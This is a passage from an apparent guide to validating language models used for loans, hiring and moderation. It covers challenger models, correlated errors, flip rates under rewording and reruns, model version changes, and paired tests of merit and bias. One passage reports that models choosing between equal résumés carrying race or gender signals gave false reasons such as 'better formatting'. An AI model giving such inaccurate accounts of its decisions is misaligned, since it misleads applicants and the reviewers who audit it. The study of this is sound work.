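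Garnelo and Czarnecki also devised a check for memorised test data. They removed every example of one class from the prompt and asked for the labels of the removed cases. A method that learns only from the prompt must score zero, because that label never appears there. Claude recovered the labels almost perfectly for two well-known datasets, on breast cancer and iris flowers. A validator who uses public data can run the same check before accepting a result that favours a language model.

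### Text

For text, the strongest cheap challenger is usually an encoder, a small language model such as BERT, fine-tuned to output a label directly. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared encoders with prompted commercial models on film reviews, news articles and other standard datasets. Fine-tuned encoders were more accurate at sorting news articles by topic, and cost $5.73 to $10.44 per million articles, compared with $276 to $1,272 for prompting. On another dataset, BERT and a smaller version of it both reached an F1 of 99.4%, leaving a larger model almost no room to improve.

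These results apply to tasks with fixed labels and plenty of labelled examples. A news article's topic is usually obvious from its words, but whether a post is harassment can depend on who wrote it and to whom. Encoders also learn the habits of the people who labelled their training data, and these habits vary between regions and annotation cultures. *xList-Hate* (2026), a paper on detecting hate speech, cites promising results for prompted models on datasets that differ in both.

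A platform should test both the prompted model and the encoder on posts written after the encoder's training data were collected, and report results separately for new slang and recently changed rules. An operator can add a new rule to a prompt in minutes, while the encoder needs newly labelled posts. Both systems need fresh validation after the change, but the prompted model may be ready for it sooner. If the two are equally accurate, the encoder is cheaper, and it is also easier to validate because the platform can keep its weights fixed and read a score for every decision.

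### Files that mix documents and figures

A mortgage file contains forms, bank statements and free-text descriptions of payments, so neither a boosted tree nor a small encoder can take the whole file unmodified as input. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu et al., 2026) tests language models on this kind of material. It has 47 questions adapted from what users asked a working loan assistant, with four synthetic applicants for each question. Typical questions are which deposits count as large and whether the payroll deposits match the employers named in the application.

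The best closed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 80.8%, with partial credit for incomplete lists. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 80.7%. Gemini answered 97.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly but scored only 72.2% on questions that asked for a list of transactions, mostly because it listed too many. The researchers then had each model rate its confidence in each transaction from 1 to 5, and software deleted every transaction rated below 5. This raised Gemini's overall score to 83.6% but lowered DeepSeek's to 77.8%. The researchers chose the cutoff by trying several on Gemini, apparently on the benchmark itself, so Gemini's gain may be somewhat inflated.

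Four of the nine researchers work for Tidalwave, a mortgage software firm that helped fund the work and could benefit from evidence that ordinary models need an extra layer. The bigger limitation is that the study didn't test loan officers or conventional software. Tired people reading bank statements also miss things, so it's unclear whether an error rate of nearly 20% is worse than theirs. A lender could give the same files to its own staff, with a normal time limit, and have a second team decide the correct answers. It would also have to check how much the errors affect final loan decisions, since the benchmark only measures answers to questions about an application.

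### Letting each model do part of the work

If language models handle text well and boosted trees handle tables well, it makes sense to combine them. In a hybrid, the language model turns text into fields, and a conventional model trained on past outcomes turns all the fields into a score. For a small-business loan, the language model might extract from the owner's letter how long the business has operated and whether it has lost a major customer. A logistic regression would then score the application using those facts along with income and debt.

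Validation is easier when the language model extracts fields from a letter and a regression scores them. A reviewer can check the extracted fields against the letter the same day, without waiting two years to see whether the borrower repays, and can inspect the regression like any other scorecard. The advantage disappears if the language model extracts something like "overall credit quality", because that field is itself a risk score.

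Testing a hybrid requires comparing three systems: the conventional model without the text, the same model with the extracted fields, and the language model alone. The difference between the first two measures what the text adds. Without the conventional model as a baseline, a lender could attribute accuracy to the language model that came from the ordinary fields. This risk is greater in a reversed hybrid, which puts a conventional classifier's probability into the language model's prompt, because the language model can score well just by repeating that probability.

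Another way to measure what a language model adds is to let the data choose its weight in a combined forecast:

combined forecast = (1 − φ) × conventional forecast + φ × language-model forecast

If φ is zero, the language model adds nothing. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* estimated φ for the returns on LendingClub loans. In the first attempt, GPT's weight was 1.7%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data on those loans consist mostly of structured fields, so the result is weak evidence about whether a language model would help with long letters or business plans.

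In content moderation, *xList-Hate* describes hybrids in which a language model writes a rationale for each post and an encoder learns from the post, the rationale or both. These rationales are harder to check than extracted facts. A reviewer can confirm that a post names a particular group, but a persuasive rationale for why the post is hateful already contains the judgement the encoder is supposed to make.

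### Why a second language model is a weak check

A second language model is quick to run as a challenger and needs no training data. Its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the model being validated. If both models give the same wrong answers on 100 of 1,000 cases, comparing them will reveal none of those errors.

| | Errors unrelated | Errors mostly shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
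| Only the first wrong | 90 | 40 |
| Only the second wrong | 90 | 40 |
| Both right | 810 | 860 |

A reviewer who examines every disagreement finds 90 of the first model's 100 mistakes if the two models' errors are unrelated, but only 40 if the errors are mostly shared. The models also agree on more cases when they share errors (92% in the second column, compared with 82% in the first), and this higher agreement makes the less useful check look more reassuring.

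Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar different models' errors were in a hiring task. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairs by hand. They defined a model's error as its rating minus the human one. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Choosing models from different companies made little difference to the correlation, and more accurate models had more similar errors.

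Some of that correlation may come from errors in the human ratings. If a rater underrated a résumé, every model that rated it correctly would appear to make the same error. But Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions, which have an agreed answer. When two models were both wrong on a question with three wrong options, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

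They also found that a language model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks their answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes. A validator who uses one language model to label the test cases may therefore unfairly favor another language model over a boosted tree.

Agreement between models can also reflect good judgement rather than shared error. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, both as base models and after post-training, which includes instruction tuning. At least nine of the ten rejected the same candidate in 5.6% of cases before post-training and 17.3% after, compared with about 1% if the models had chosen at random. The post-trained models' choices also depended more on skills, degrees and job titles, so they probably agree partly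 because they are better at identifying who fits the job.

Mistakes that models share harm applicants in a way that no single employer's validation would detect. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but applicants rejected because of a shared error can't avoid it by applying elsewhere.

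Hate-speech moderation seems to have the opposite problem, with systems disagreeing about the same content. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people. The systems included general models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and Google's Perspective. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2.

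Comparing scores overstates how often the systems' decisions differ, because the systems use different scales. OpenAI's service appeared to flag anything above about 0.40 and Mistral's anything above 0.629, so a score of 0.5 meant removal under OpenAI's service and approval under Mistral's. But some disagreements were too large to be explained by the different scales. Mistral's service gave sentences praising "alt-right members" an average score of 0.957, while GPT-4o gave them 0.000.

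Two models can make the same errors and still disagree widely, because both can misjudge the same posts relative to the others while one scores everything higher. Fasching and Lelkes also deliberately gave the general models no definition of hate speech, so each applied its own. Their result is a good reason for a platform to put its own rule in the prompt, but it doesn't show which system was right.

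A second language model is useful for finding cases that need human review. The validator should send reviewers a sample of the cases where the two models disagree and a random sample of those where they agree, because errors shared by both models appear only in the second group. A model trained on the organisation's own outcomes is probably a better challenger than a second language model, because it learned from different data.

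### People as the challenger

Most organisations already have a rival process, the people who make the decisions now. Before comparing a model with them, the validator needs to know how often they agree with one another. Suppose two moderators independently review 1,000 posts. Both remove 60, both keep 860, and they disagree on 80. They agree on 92% of posts, but since each removes only 10%, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance they cover:

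kappa = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the moderators' kappa with each other is about 0.56 and the language model's kappa with each of them is about the same, the model reproduces their decisions about as well as a colleague would. Someone who saw only the 92% agreement rate might expect the model to match their decisions much more closely.

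Kim and colleagues rated résumés by hand and compared their ratings with those of language models. The correlations ranged from 0.30 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.73 for Amazon's Nova Pro. Judging whether 0.73 is good requires a second set of human ratings, to show how closely people agree with each other. Nova Pro would be nearly as good a match as another recruiter if two recruiters' ratings had a correlation of 0.75, but a poor substitute if their correlation was 0.95.

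Reviewers must work without seeing the model's answer, because people who see a suggested label tend to accept it. They should also have the same information as the model. An underwriter who phoned the applicant had information that the prompt lacks, and a moderator who saw the whole conversation had more information than a model that received one post. Old decisions are a poor substitute for a fresh review because the people who made them may have had such extra information, and because each decision usually records only one person's view.

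High agreement with human reviewers shows that a model can reproduce current practice, including its mistakes. If recruiters undervalue applicants with career breaks, a model that does the same will score higher than one that corrects the error. Having several people discuss the disputed cases reduces individual mistakes, but it can't remove a prejudice they all share.

Lenders can go further because they can see which loans were repaid. A bank could ask underwriters to rate a few hundred old approved applications, with names and results hidden, and check whether their rankings or the model's better match actual repayment. The sample would need enough defaults to detect a difference in accuracy. The test would cover only applicants the bank approved, but within that group it could show that the model predicts repayment better than the underwriters do, even where the two disagree.

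## Experiments that change only what should not matter: wording, order, reruns and versions

Back-tests need outcomes, and head-to-head comparisons need a rival system. A validator who has neither can still change something that shouldn't affect a decision, such as the wording of the prompt, and count how many decisions change. Their share is the flip rate:

flip rate = cases decided differently / cases decided under both versions

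Suppose a lender runs 20,000 applications through a model twice, using two prompts that mean the same thing. The model approves 30% of the applications with each prompt, but its decisions differ on 5% of the 20,000.

| | Prompt B approves | Prompt B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A approves | 5,500 | 500 | 6,000 |
| Prompt A refuses | 500 | 13,500 | 14,000 |
| Total | 6,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 |

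The two prompts have the same approval rate, but 1,000 applicants got different decisions under them. A lender that compared only the totals would miss this. Half of those applicants were approved only under prompt A, so 500 of its 6,000 approvals, or one in 12, depended on the wording.

If each applicant has one right answer, one of the prompts must be wrong about each of those 1,000. The two prompts' error rates therefore add up to at least 5%, and the lender learns this without waiting to see who repays. A low flip rate proves much less, because a system that refuses everybody never flips. In Roy and colleagues' experiment, MiniMax-M3 never flipped on the backend résumé because it shortlisted every version. A flip test therefore needs a second test that changes relevant facts.

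### Whether newer models are steadier

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts that contained worked examples, and the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B changed by up to 76 percentage points. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate this sensitivity. How well a format worked for one model did not reliably predict how well it would work for another.

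Part of the measured effect of wording came from how researchers scored the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 prompt templates on seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When they scored Gemma-2 by the probabilities it gave to the permitted answers, its accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

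That result is reassuring about Gemma's knowledge but less reassuring about a classifier in use, where the scoring software is part of the configured system. If a model writes "I would grant this loan" and the software searches for the word "approve", the software may record no decision or the wrong one. That error affects the applicant even if a more flexible reader would have understood the answer.

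Average accuracy can also stay steady while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%. The 27% of questions with mixed results is not a flip rate between two prompts, because twelve templates give an answer more chances to change than two do.

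Newer models have improved unevenly. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest accuracy loss from each kind of change.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 points |
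| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 points | 0.8 points | 5.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 points | 21.6 points | 0.0 points |

Stray quotation marks and line breaks badly disrupted the small Llama model but hardly affected the two commercial models, though typos still did. Asking Claude to reason step by step raised its accuracy, but the average loss from three word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and its tidy phrasing may have made some questions easier, so human rewording could lower accuracy more.

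Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 date from 2025, and their developers have each since released a new generation, so current models may be steadier. But the difference between typos and paraphrases matters for screening, because an organisation can keep the wording of its own prompt constant but cannot control the spelling in an applicant's letter.

### One complaint in 36 styles

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) is the most careful test of writing style in a real decision task. It used complaints that American consumers had filed about financial companies. Three systems decided whether each complaint deserved no action, a non-monetary remedy such as a corrected record, or money. Two were small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 and GPT-5-mini from 2025, both much less capable than GPT-6. The third was Jev, TypeSafe AI's recent decision model.

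GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to keep all the facts. The styles combined two ages, three kinds of place (urban, suburban and rural), two levels of education and three of socioeconomic status. Priest registered the main hypotheses in advance and tested them once, on 1,000 complaints not used in the earlier analysis.

Complaints written in older, college-educated or higher-status styles got slightly better remedies. No system's rate of monetary awards differed between groups by more than 0.5 percentage points. When Priest added the 2,000 complaints from the exploratory stage, the largest gap rose to 0.84 points. This gap was in GPT-4o-mini's awards, which were about 8% less frequent for low-status styles than for high-status ones.

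Individual complaints fared worse than the group averages suggest.

| System | Complaints awarded money | Two versions get different monetary decisions | Complaints without a unanimous decision across 36 styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | set to match each GPT model | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate of 3.8% is high relative to its award rate of 8.6%. In half of the disagreements, or 1.9% of all pairs, the first version wins money and the second doesn't. A complainant who won money with one version would therefore have about a 22% chance (1.9/8.6) of losing it with another. For GPT-5-mini the chance is about 28%.

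Little of this instability is prejudice against a type of writer. When Jev estimated the probability of a monetary award, the styles' consistent effects explained only 1.6% of the variation between versions of the same complaint. Another 47% came from which of the two models had rewritten the complaint, and most of the rest came from the particular wording. Some of the instability is unrelated to wording. When GPT-4o-mini decided identical texts again days later, 2.8% of its choices among the three remedies changed.

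Rewriting can also alter facts by accident. Priest had two other language models check for this, and they flagged changes that could affect the remedy in 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites, but rarely in the same ones. Removing every rewrite that either model flagged lowered GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate on the audited complaints only from 5.0% to 4.7%, so altered facts probably explain little of the disagreement.

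To check that the systems responded to the substance of complaints, Priest changed the facts in 200 of them. One edit added a documented bank error and a loss, and another made the problem the customer's own mistake. GPT-4o-mini's rate of monetary awards differed by 91.5 percentage points between the two. Across the three systems, the average effect of these edits on the remedy was 49 to 387 times as large as the largest style gap, so the remedies did depend on what the complaints said. The individual flips are no less serious, because the style gaps are averages, in which flips in opposite directions cancel out.

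Priest then tried to remove the effect of style by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite every version in the same plain, polite, chronological form before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its status gap by 87%, and the model still responded to the facts almost as strongly. A repeat on 100 complaints was too small to confirm the reduction. With Jev, the same rewriting reversed the age and education gaps, and younger and less educated styles did slightly better.

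Individual decisions did not become clearly more consistent for either system, probably because the standard version is itself a paraphrase, and a different paraphrase might have led to a different decision. The plain rewrites were also less emotional, which could hide distress that a firm ought to notice. Priest recommends keeping the original complaint for the case record and for human reviewers.

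### Presentation and order in résumé screening

Résumés vary in appearance even more than complaints do. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote profiles for six fictional candidates in each of 17 occupations: two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. They turned each profile into a bulleted résumé and four variants. One was wordier, one used paragraphs, one was polished like AI-written prose, and one imitated the jumbled text that software can produce when extracting text from a document. Automatic checks rejected five of the 510 résumés for changing the evidence about the candidate.

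Each model scored every résumé separately, and the researchers compared candidates' scores in pairs. A flip means that the higher-scoring candidate in a pair changed.

| System | Stronger candidate scored higher | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Keyword matching (BM25) | 48.8% | 4.0% |

Llama was the most accurate of the language models but reversed almost three in ten comparisons. Keyword matching rarely reversed a comparison, mostly because the variants kept the keywords, but it was worse at finding the stronger candidate.

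These flip rates can't be compared directly with Priest's. Chen and Xiao also count a flip when a tie becomes a one-point lead, which wouldn't matter to an employer that shortlists everyone above a cutoff. Six candidates make 15 pairs per occupation, and three of those pairs have equally qualified candidates, so neither order is wrong. But Chen and Xiao changed the presentation of both candidates in a pair together. Real applicants use different templates, so the effect on a real ranking could be larger.

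A more serious limitation is that all the models have 2 to 8 billion parameters and most date from 2024, so the study is weak evidence about current commercial systems. An employer that runs a small open model on its own machines to protect applicants' privacy should still take the result seriously. For Qwen2.5-7B, the only model with a published breakdown, jumbled layout caused the most flips (47.2%) and wordiness the fewest (25.2%). Cleaning up the text extraction may therefore be an easy way to reduce flips.

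Roy and colleagues tested much newer open-weight models and found a different weakness when the models compared résumés directly. All four models were more likely to choose the stronger candidate when that candidate's résumé came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and these two models picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. The researchers also showed the models four résumés in all 24 possible orders. The strongest candidate was most likely to be chosen when their résumé came last, and less likely the nearer it was to the top.

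Scoring each résumé in its own prompt avoids this problem, because there is no order. Scores also contain more information than pass/fail answers. Roy and colleagues estimated how much each required qualification affected the result, for 56 combinations of job and model. The effects differed between qualifications in 39 combinations when the models gave scores, but in only 15 when they answered "shortlist" or "reject".

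A pass/fail answer may therefore look steadier only because it responds to fewer changes. But asking about each qualification separately does not work reliably for every model. When the researchers removed required qualifications, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected the removal 87% of the time and MiniMax-M3 only 26%. An employer that needs direct comparisons can run each one in both orders and treat a change of winner as a tie.

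### Irrelevant details

An applicant's file also contains facts that have no bearing on the decision. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, tested how such facts affect a risk score. They invented 50 psychiatric patients with 15 relevant characteristics each and asked four models to score the risk of hospitalisation. They then added irrelevant details, such as eye colour, favourite season and whether the patient liked chocolate, five at a time up to a maximum of 50. Each model scored each version five times under each of four prompts, for 44,000 runs in total.

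The added details moved scores away from their starting values, and the first five had the largest effect. As more details accumulated, the shift grew significantly under all four prompts for GPT-4o mini, three for Llama 3.3 70B, two for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (a model from early 2026) and one for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The abstract's statement that instability increased across all models and prompts is therefore too strong.

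The large first shift is also weaker evidence of an effect than it seems. The researchers measured the absolute difference between the average score with the extra details and the average without them. This difference is zero for the baseline, which is compared with itself, and it can never be negative. Two averages of five variable runs will usually differ a little even if the details have no effect, so the first step would show a rise anyway. A second set of baseline runs would have shown how much of the shift was ordinary variation.

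Some of the "irrelevant" details, such as exercise and relationship status, might reasonably affect a psychiatric assessment, but others clearly shouldn't. In some responses, having a driving licence added 0.5 to the risk and being bilingual subtracted 0.5, each with a medical-sounding reason. The prompts required a numerical assessment of the factors, which probably encouraged the models to use every detail they were given. A lender that asks a model to weigh every fact in a file may have the same problem, and can avoid some of it by leaving out facts the decision doesn't need.

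### Why identical inputs give different outputs

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same output. On hosted models it often doesn't, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained in 2025.

The cause begins with rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer kept only three significant digits and added 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it would round 100.4 to 100, do the same again, and end with 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, then 100.8, which it would round to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

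A supplier's server handles requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers, which can slightly change the result. The calculation may be exactly repeatable for any given batch, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, but the same request lands in different batches at different times. Whether a borderline applicant gets a loan could therefore depend on how busy the server was. These small differences change the answer only when the two leading tokens are almost equally probable, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026).

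Models that write out their reasoning are more prone to vary between reruns, because one different token near the start can change the rest of the reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of graphics processors also affect the output. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that some differences remained even when requests were sent one at a time, and attributed them to caching, in which the server reuses earlier calculations for the beginning of a prompt.

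In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how often repeated runs disagree. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared two answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of the runs differed from the majority verdict. The disagreement was concentrated in a minority of tasks. In the median task, 4% of runs differed from the majority for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, but in 28% of tasks more than 20% did.

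This flip rate compares each run with the majority answer rather than with another run. If 14% of runs on a yes-or-no case differ from the majority, two runs chosen at random will disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

The test made disagreement likely. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of nearly equal quality, used the default temperature of 1 and shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some of the variation comes from order. GPT-4o-mini tended to pick the answer shown first, the opposite of what Roy and colleagues found with résumés. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the disagreement but didn't end it. Both models are small and date from 2024 and 2025. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a current model sorting ordinary loan files, most of which aren't borderline.

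An organisation that runs its own model can make the outputs exactly repeatable. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and got identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs. The first version took about 61.5% longer to answer, and a later one reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

If a model's decisions are repeatable, reviewers can reconstruct a disputed one, but the decision may still depend on the prompt's wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), language models picked 20 genes from a list of borderline candidates. Some models picked nearly the same genes each time they were given the same prompt, but their selections for two similar prompts barely overlapped.

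A validator should run the same prompt twice before comparing two prompts. If 2% of decisions change between identical runs and 5% change between the two prompts, not all of the 5% is due to wording.

### When the supplier changes or retires a model

Suppliers usually offer a model under both a general name, such as gpt-4o, and dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. The supplier can switch the general name to a newer version at any time, but the dated version is supposed to stay the same. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends using the dated version and recording it with each result, a practice known as pinning. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), suppliers publish release notes but rarely say which behaviour has got worse, so customers have to find out for themselves.

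An update can raise average accuracy and still introduce new errors. If accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, the new version may have corrected 5% of decisions and made another 3% wrong, for a flip rate of 8%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested ways to predict the new errors without knowing the right answers. The new model's confidence helped on multiple-choice questions, and comparisons between the two models' probabilities helped on harder mathematics and code, but no method worked everywhere.

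Average performance doesn't always improve either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how five updates to models that grade essays affected their agreement with human graders, using a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Agreement rose by between 0.025 and 0.059 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, then fell by between 0.090 and 0.128 with Sonnet 4.6. All five updates changed how harshly the models graded, but not in a consistent direction.

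*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared versions of models that judge whether a document answers a search query. It found that judgments could be more stable across minor updates than across a change of generation. However, a prompt that led the model through a detailed rubric was less stable across minor updates than a simpler one. The researchers suspect that a change in one step of the rubric can alter the whole result. Long checklists make a lender's decisions easier to review, but this instability is a drawback.

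Pinning a model prevents unannounced version changes, but its decisions can still vary between reruns. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran two pinned versions of Claude Sonnet on the same comparisons. The flip rate was 5.2% for one and 14.7% for the other, so an update can also change how repeatable the decisions are.

A model's behaviour can change even when its pinned name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a Claude model that Anthropic documents as fixed. At a low effort setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June, but in none of the later runs at the same setting. The weights may not have changed, since the supplier also controls the software that decides when the model reasons. This is a single case, but it is a good reason to rerun a fixed set of test files regularly and record the dates.

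An operator can run a pinned version only until the supplier retires it, so it needs to compare the old and new versions while both still work. It should test both on recent applications, reset the threshold for the new version and examine flipped decisions separately from the change in accuracy. With an open-weight model, the operator can keep a copy and avoid forced retirement.

### What steadies decisions

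Repeating a decision and taking the majority vote reduces run-to-run variation. In Yagubyan's data, the majority of 11 runs was enough on average to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time, and the less stable tasks needed 15 runs. The majority verdict is still least stable in the closest cases. If a model approves an applicant in 90% of runs, a majority of 11 will almost always approve. If it approves in 60%, the majority will approve only about 75% of the time, at 11 times the cost of a single run.

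Repeating one prompt also doesn't show how its wording affects the answer. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested. It may be better to spread the repeats over several wordings. Cox and colleagues did this with trivia questions, for example by asking six paraphrases once each instead of one question six times. The spread of answers then predicted wrong answers better, and accuracy didn't fall.

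In actual decisions, however, combining answers across wordings or option orders barely improved consistency. Priest took a majority vote over three standard rewrites of each complaint, and the share of GPT-4o-mini's monetary decisions that differed between versions fell only from 4.1% to 3.6%, a change that could be due to chance. Averaging Jev's probabilities over all six orders of the answer options lowered its rate from 3.3% to 3.2%. Averaging over wordings may be more useful for identifying uncertain cases than for deciding them.

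Referring borderline cases to people makes sense if flips cluster near the threshold. Suppose that 2,000 of the lender's 20,000 applications, those with scores closest to the threshold, account for 700 of the 1,000 flips. Sending them to an underwriter leaves 300 flips among 18,000 automated decisions, a rate of 1.7%. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites an earlier study of 11 classification tasks in which models' answers were more stable when their confidence was higher, which supports the idea.

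There is little direct evidence, though. Priest simulated referring the 20% of complaints about which Jev was least certain and detected no difference between writing styles in how often complaints would be referred, but didn't report whether the remaining decisions were more consistent. A lender can check this in its own flip test by counting the flips in each band of scores. Underwriters can be inconsistent too, so the lender should also give them some of the same files twice, weeks apart and in different formats, and calculate their flip rate.

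## Paired tests of merit and group bias

A paired test can show whether a résumé screener favors the better candidate. A low flip rate doesn't show this, and few employers have the data to back-test a screener. In a paired test, the validator writes two versions of a case that differ in one chosen respect. If that difference is a skill the job requires, the system should favor the version that has it, but changing only the applicant's name should not affect the result.

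### Building pairs with a known right answer

For most pairs of real candidates, there is no agreement on who is better. One may have the better degree and the other more experience, and employers weigh the two differently. Castleman and colleagues avoid this problem by giving one candidate all the other's qualifications and at least one more. If Ana matches Ben on every point and also holds a certificate the employer wants, she is the better candidate, however little weight the employer gives the certificate.

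They build the pairs in four steps:

1. A language model splits a job advertisement into required and preferred qualifications.
2. It writes a base résumé that meets all the requirements and has none of the preferred extras.
3. It makes weaker versions by removing one, two or three requirements at random, and stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications.
4. For pairs of equals, it rewords the base résumé without changing the qualifications. Each copy then gets a different signal of race and gender, either a name or something explicit, such as an award from an association of Black professionals.

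The researchers used 186 job advertisements in 25 categories, and had both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write résumés so that the results wouldn't depend on one model's style. They read 80 pairs themselves and removed four that contained minor errors. An employer can repeat the procedure with its own advertisements, and because the résumés are new, they can't have been in the tested model's training data.

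The same method works for other decisions if the validator picks a change that everyone agrees should move the decision in a particular direction. A lender can copy an old application and halve the debts, and a platform can add an explicit threat to a borderline post. Changing the occupation in a loan file would be a poor choice, because underwriters might reasonably disagree about its effect.

### How nine models did

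Each model was given two résumés and could pick one or abstain. The table shows criterion validity (how often the model picked the stronger candidate) and discriminant validity (how often it abstained when the candidates were equally strong). The ranges cover results from two sets of résumés, and every model did at least as well on the set written by Gemini as on the other set.

| Model | Picks the stronger, one qualification apart | Picks the stronger, three apart | Abstains between equals, software jobs |
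|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall, picking the stronger candidate an average of 96% of the time across all the unequal pairs. The close pairs are probably the most relevant to a competitive job, where many applicants differ by only one qualification. On those pairs, even Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick the stronger candidate 7% to 13% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

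For the median model, 93% of failures were abstentions, which take up some of a recruiter's time but don't reject anyone. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, choosing the weaker candidate in 65% of its failures. The results for Llama 3.3 70B show why a validator needs both measures. It looked excellent on equal candidates, but it abstained so often that on close pairs it picked the stronger candidate no more often than a coin toss.

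When the résumés carried signals of race or gender, most models picked one of two equal candidates more than 10% of the time instead of abstaining. They generally did so more often when the signal was an award or a membership than when it was a name. Some of the reasons they gave were false, such as "better formatting" when both résumés were formatted the same way. When the researchers removed the option to abstain, the models generally chose white men least often, though GPT-5 chose all groups at almost the same rate.

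A system that fails on unequal pairs has made a mistake under any sensible hiring policy, but passing is much weaker evidence that it judges merit well. Recruiters constantly have to decide whether six years of experience make up for a missing degree, or whether an applicant has exaggerated, and the pairs don't test either judgement. The constructed résumés also seem easier to judge than real ones. When Castleman and colleagues repeated the test for software jobs with anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit, criterion validity fell by nine percentage points on average. For Llama 3.3 70B it fell from 72% to 43%.

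### From human employers to language models

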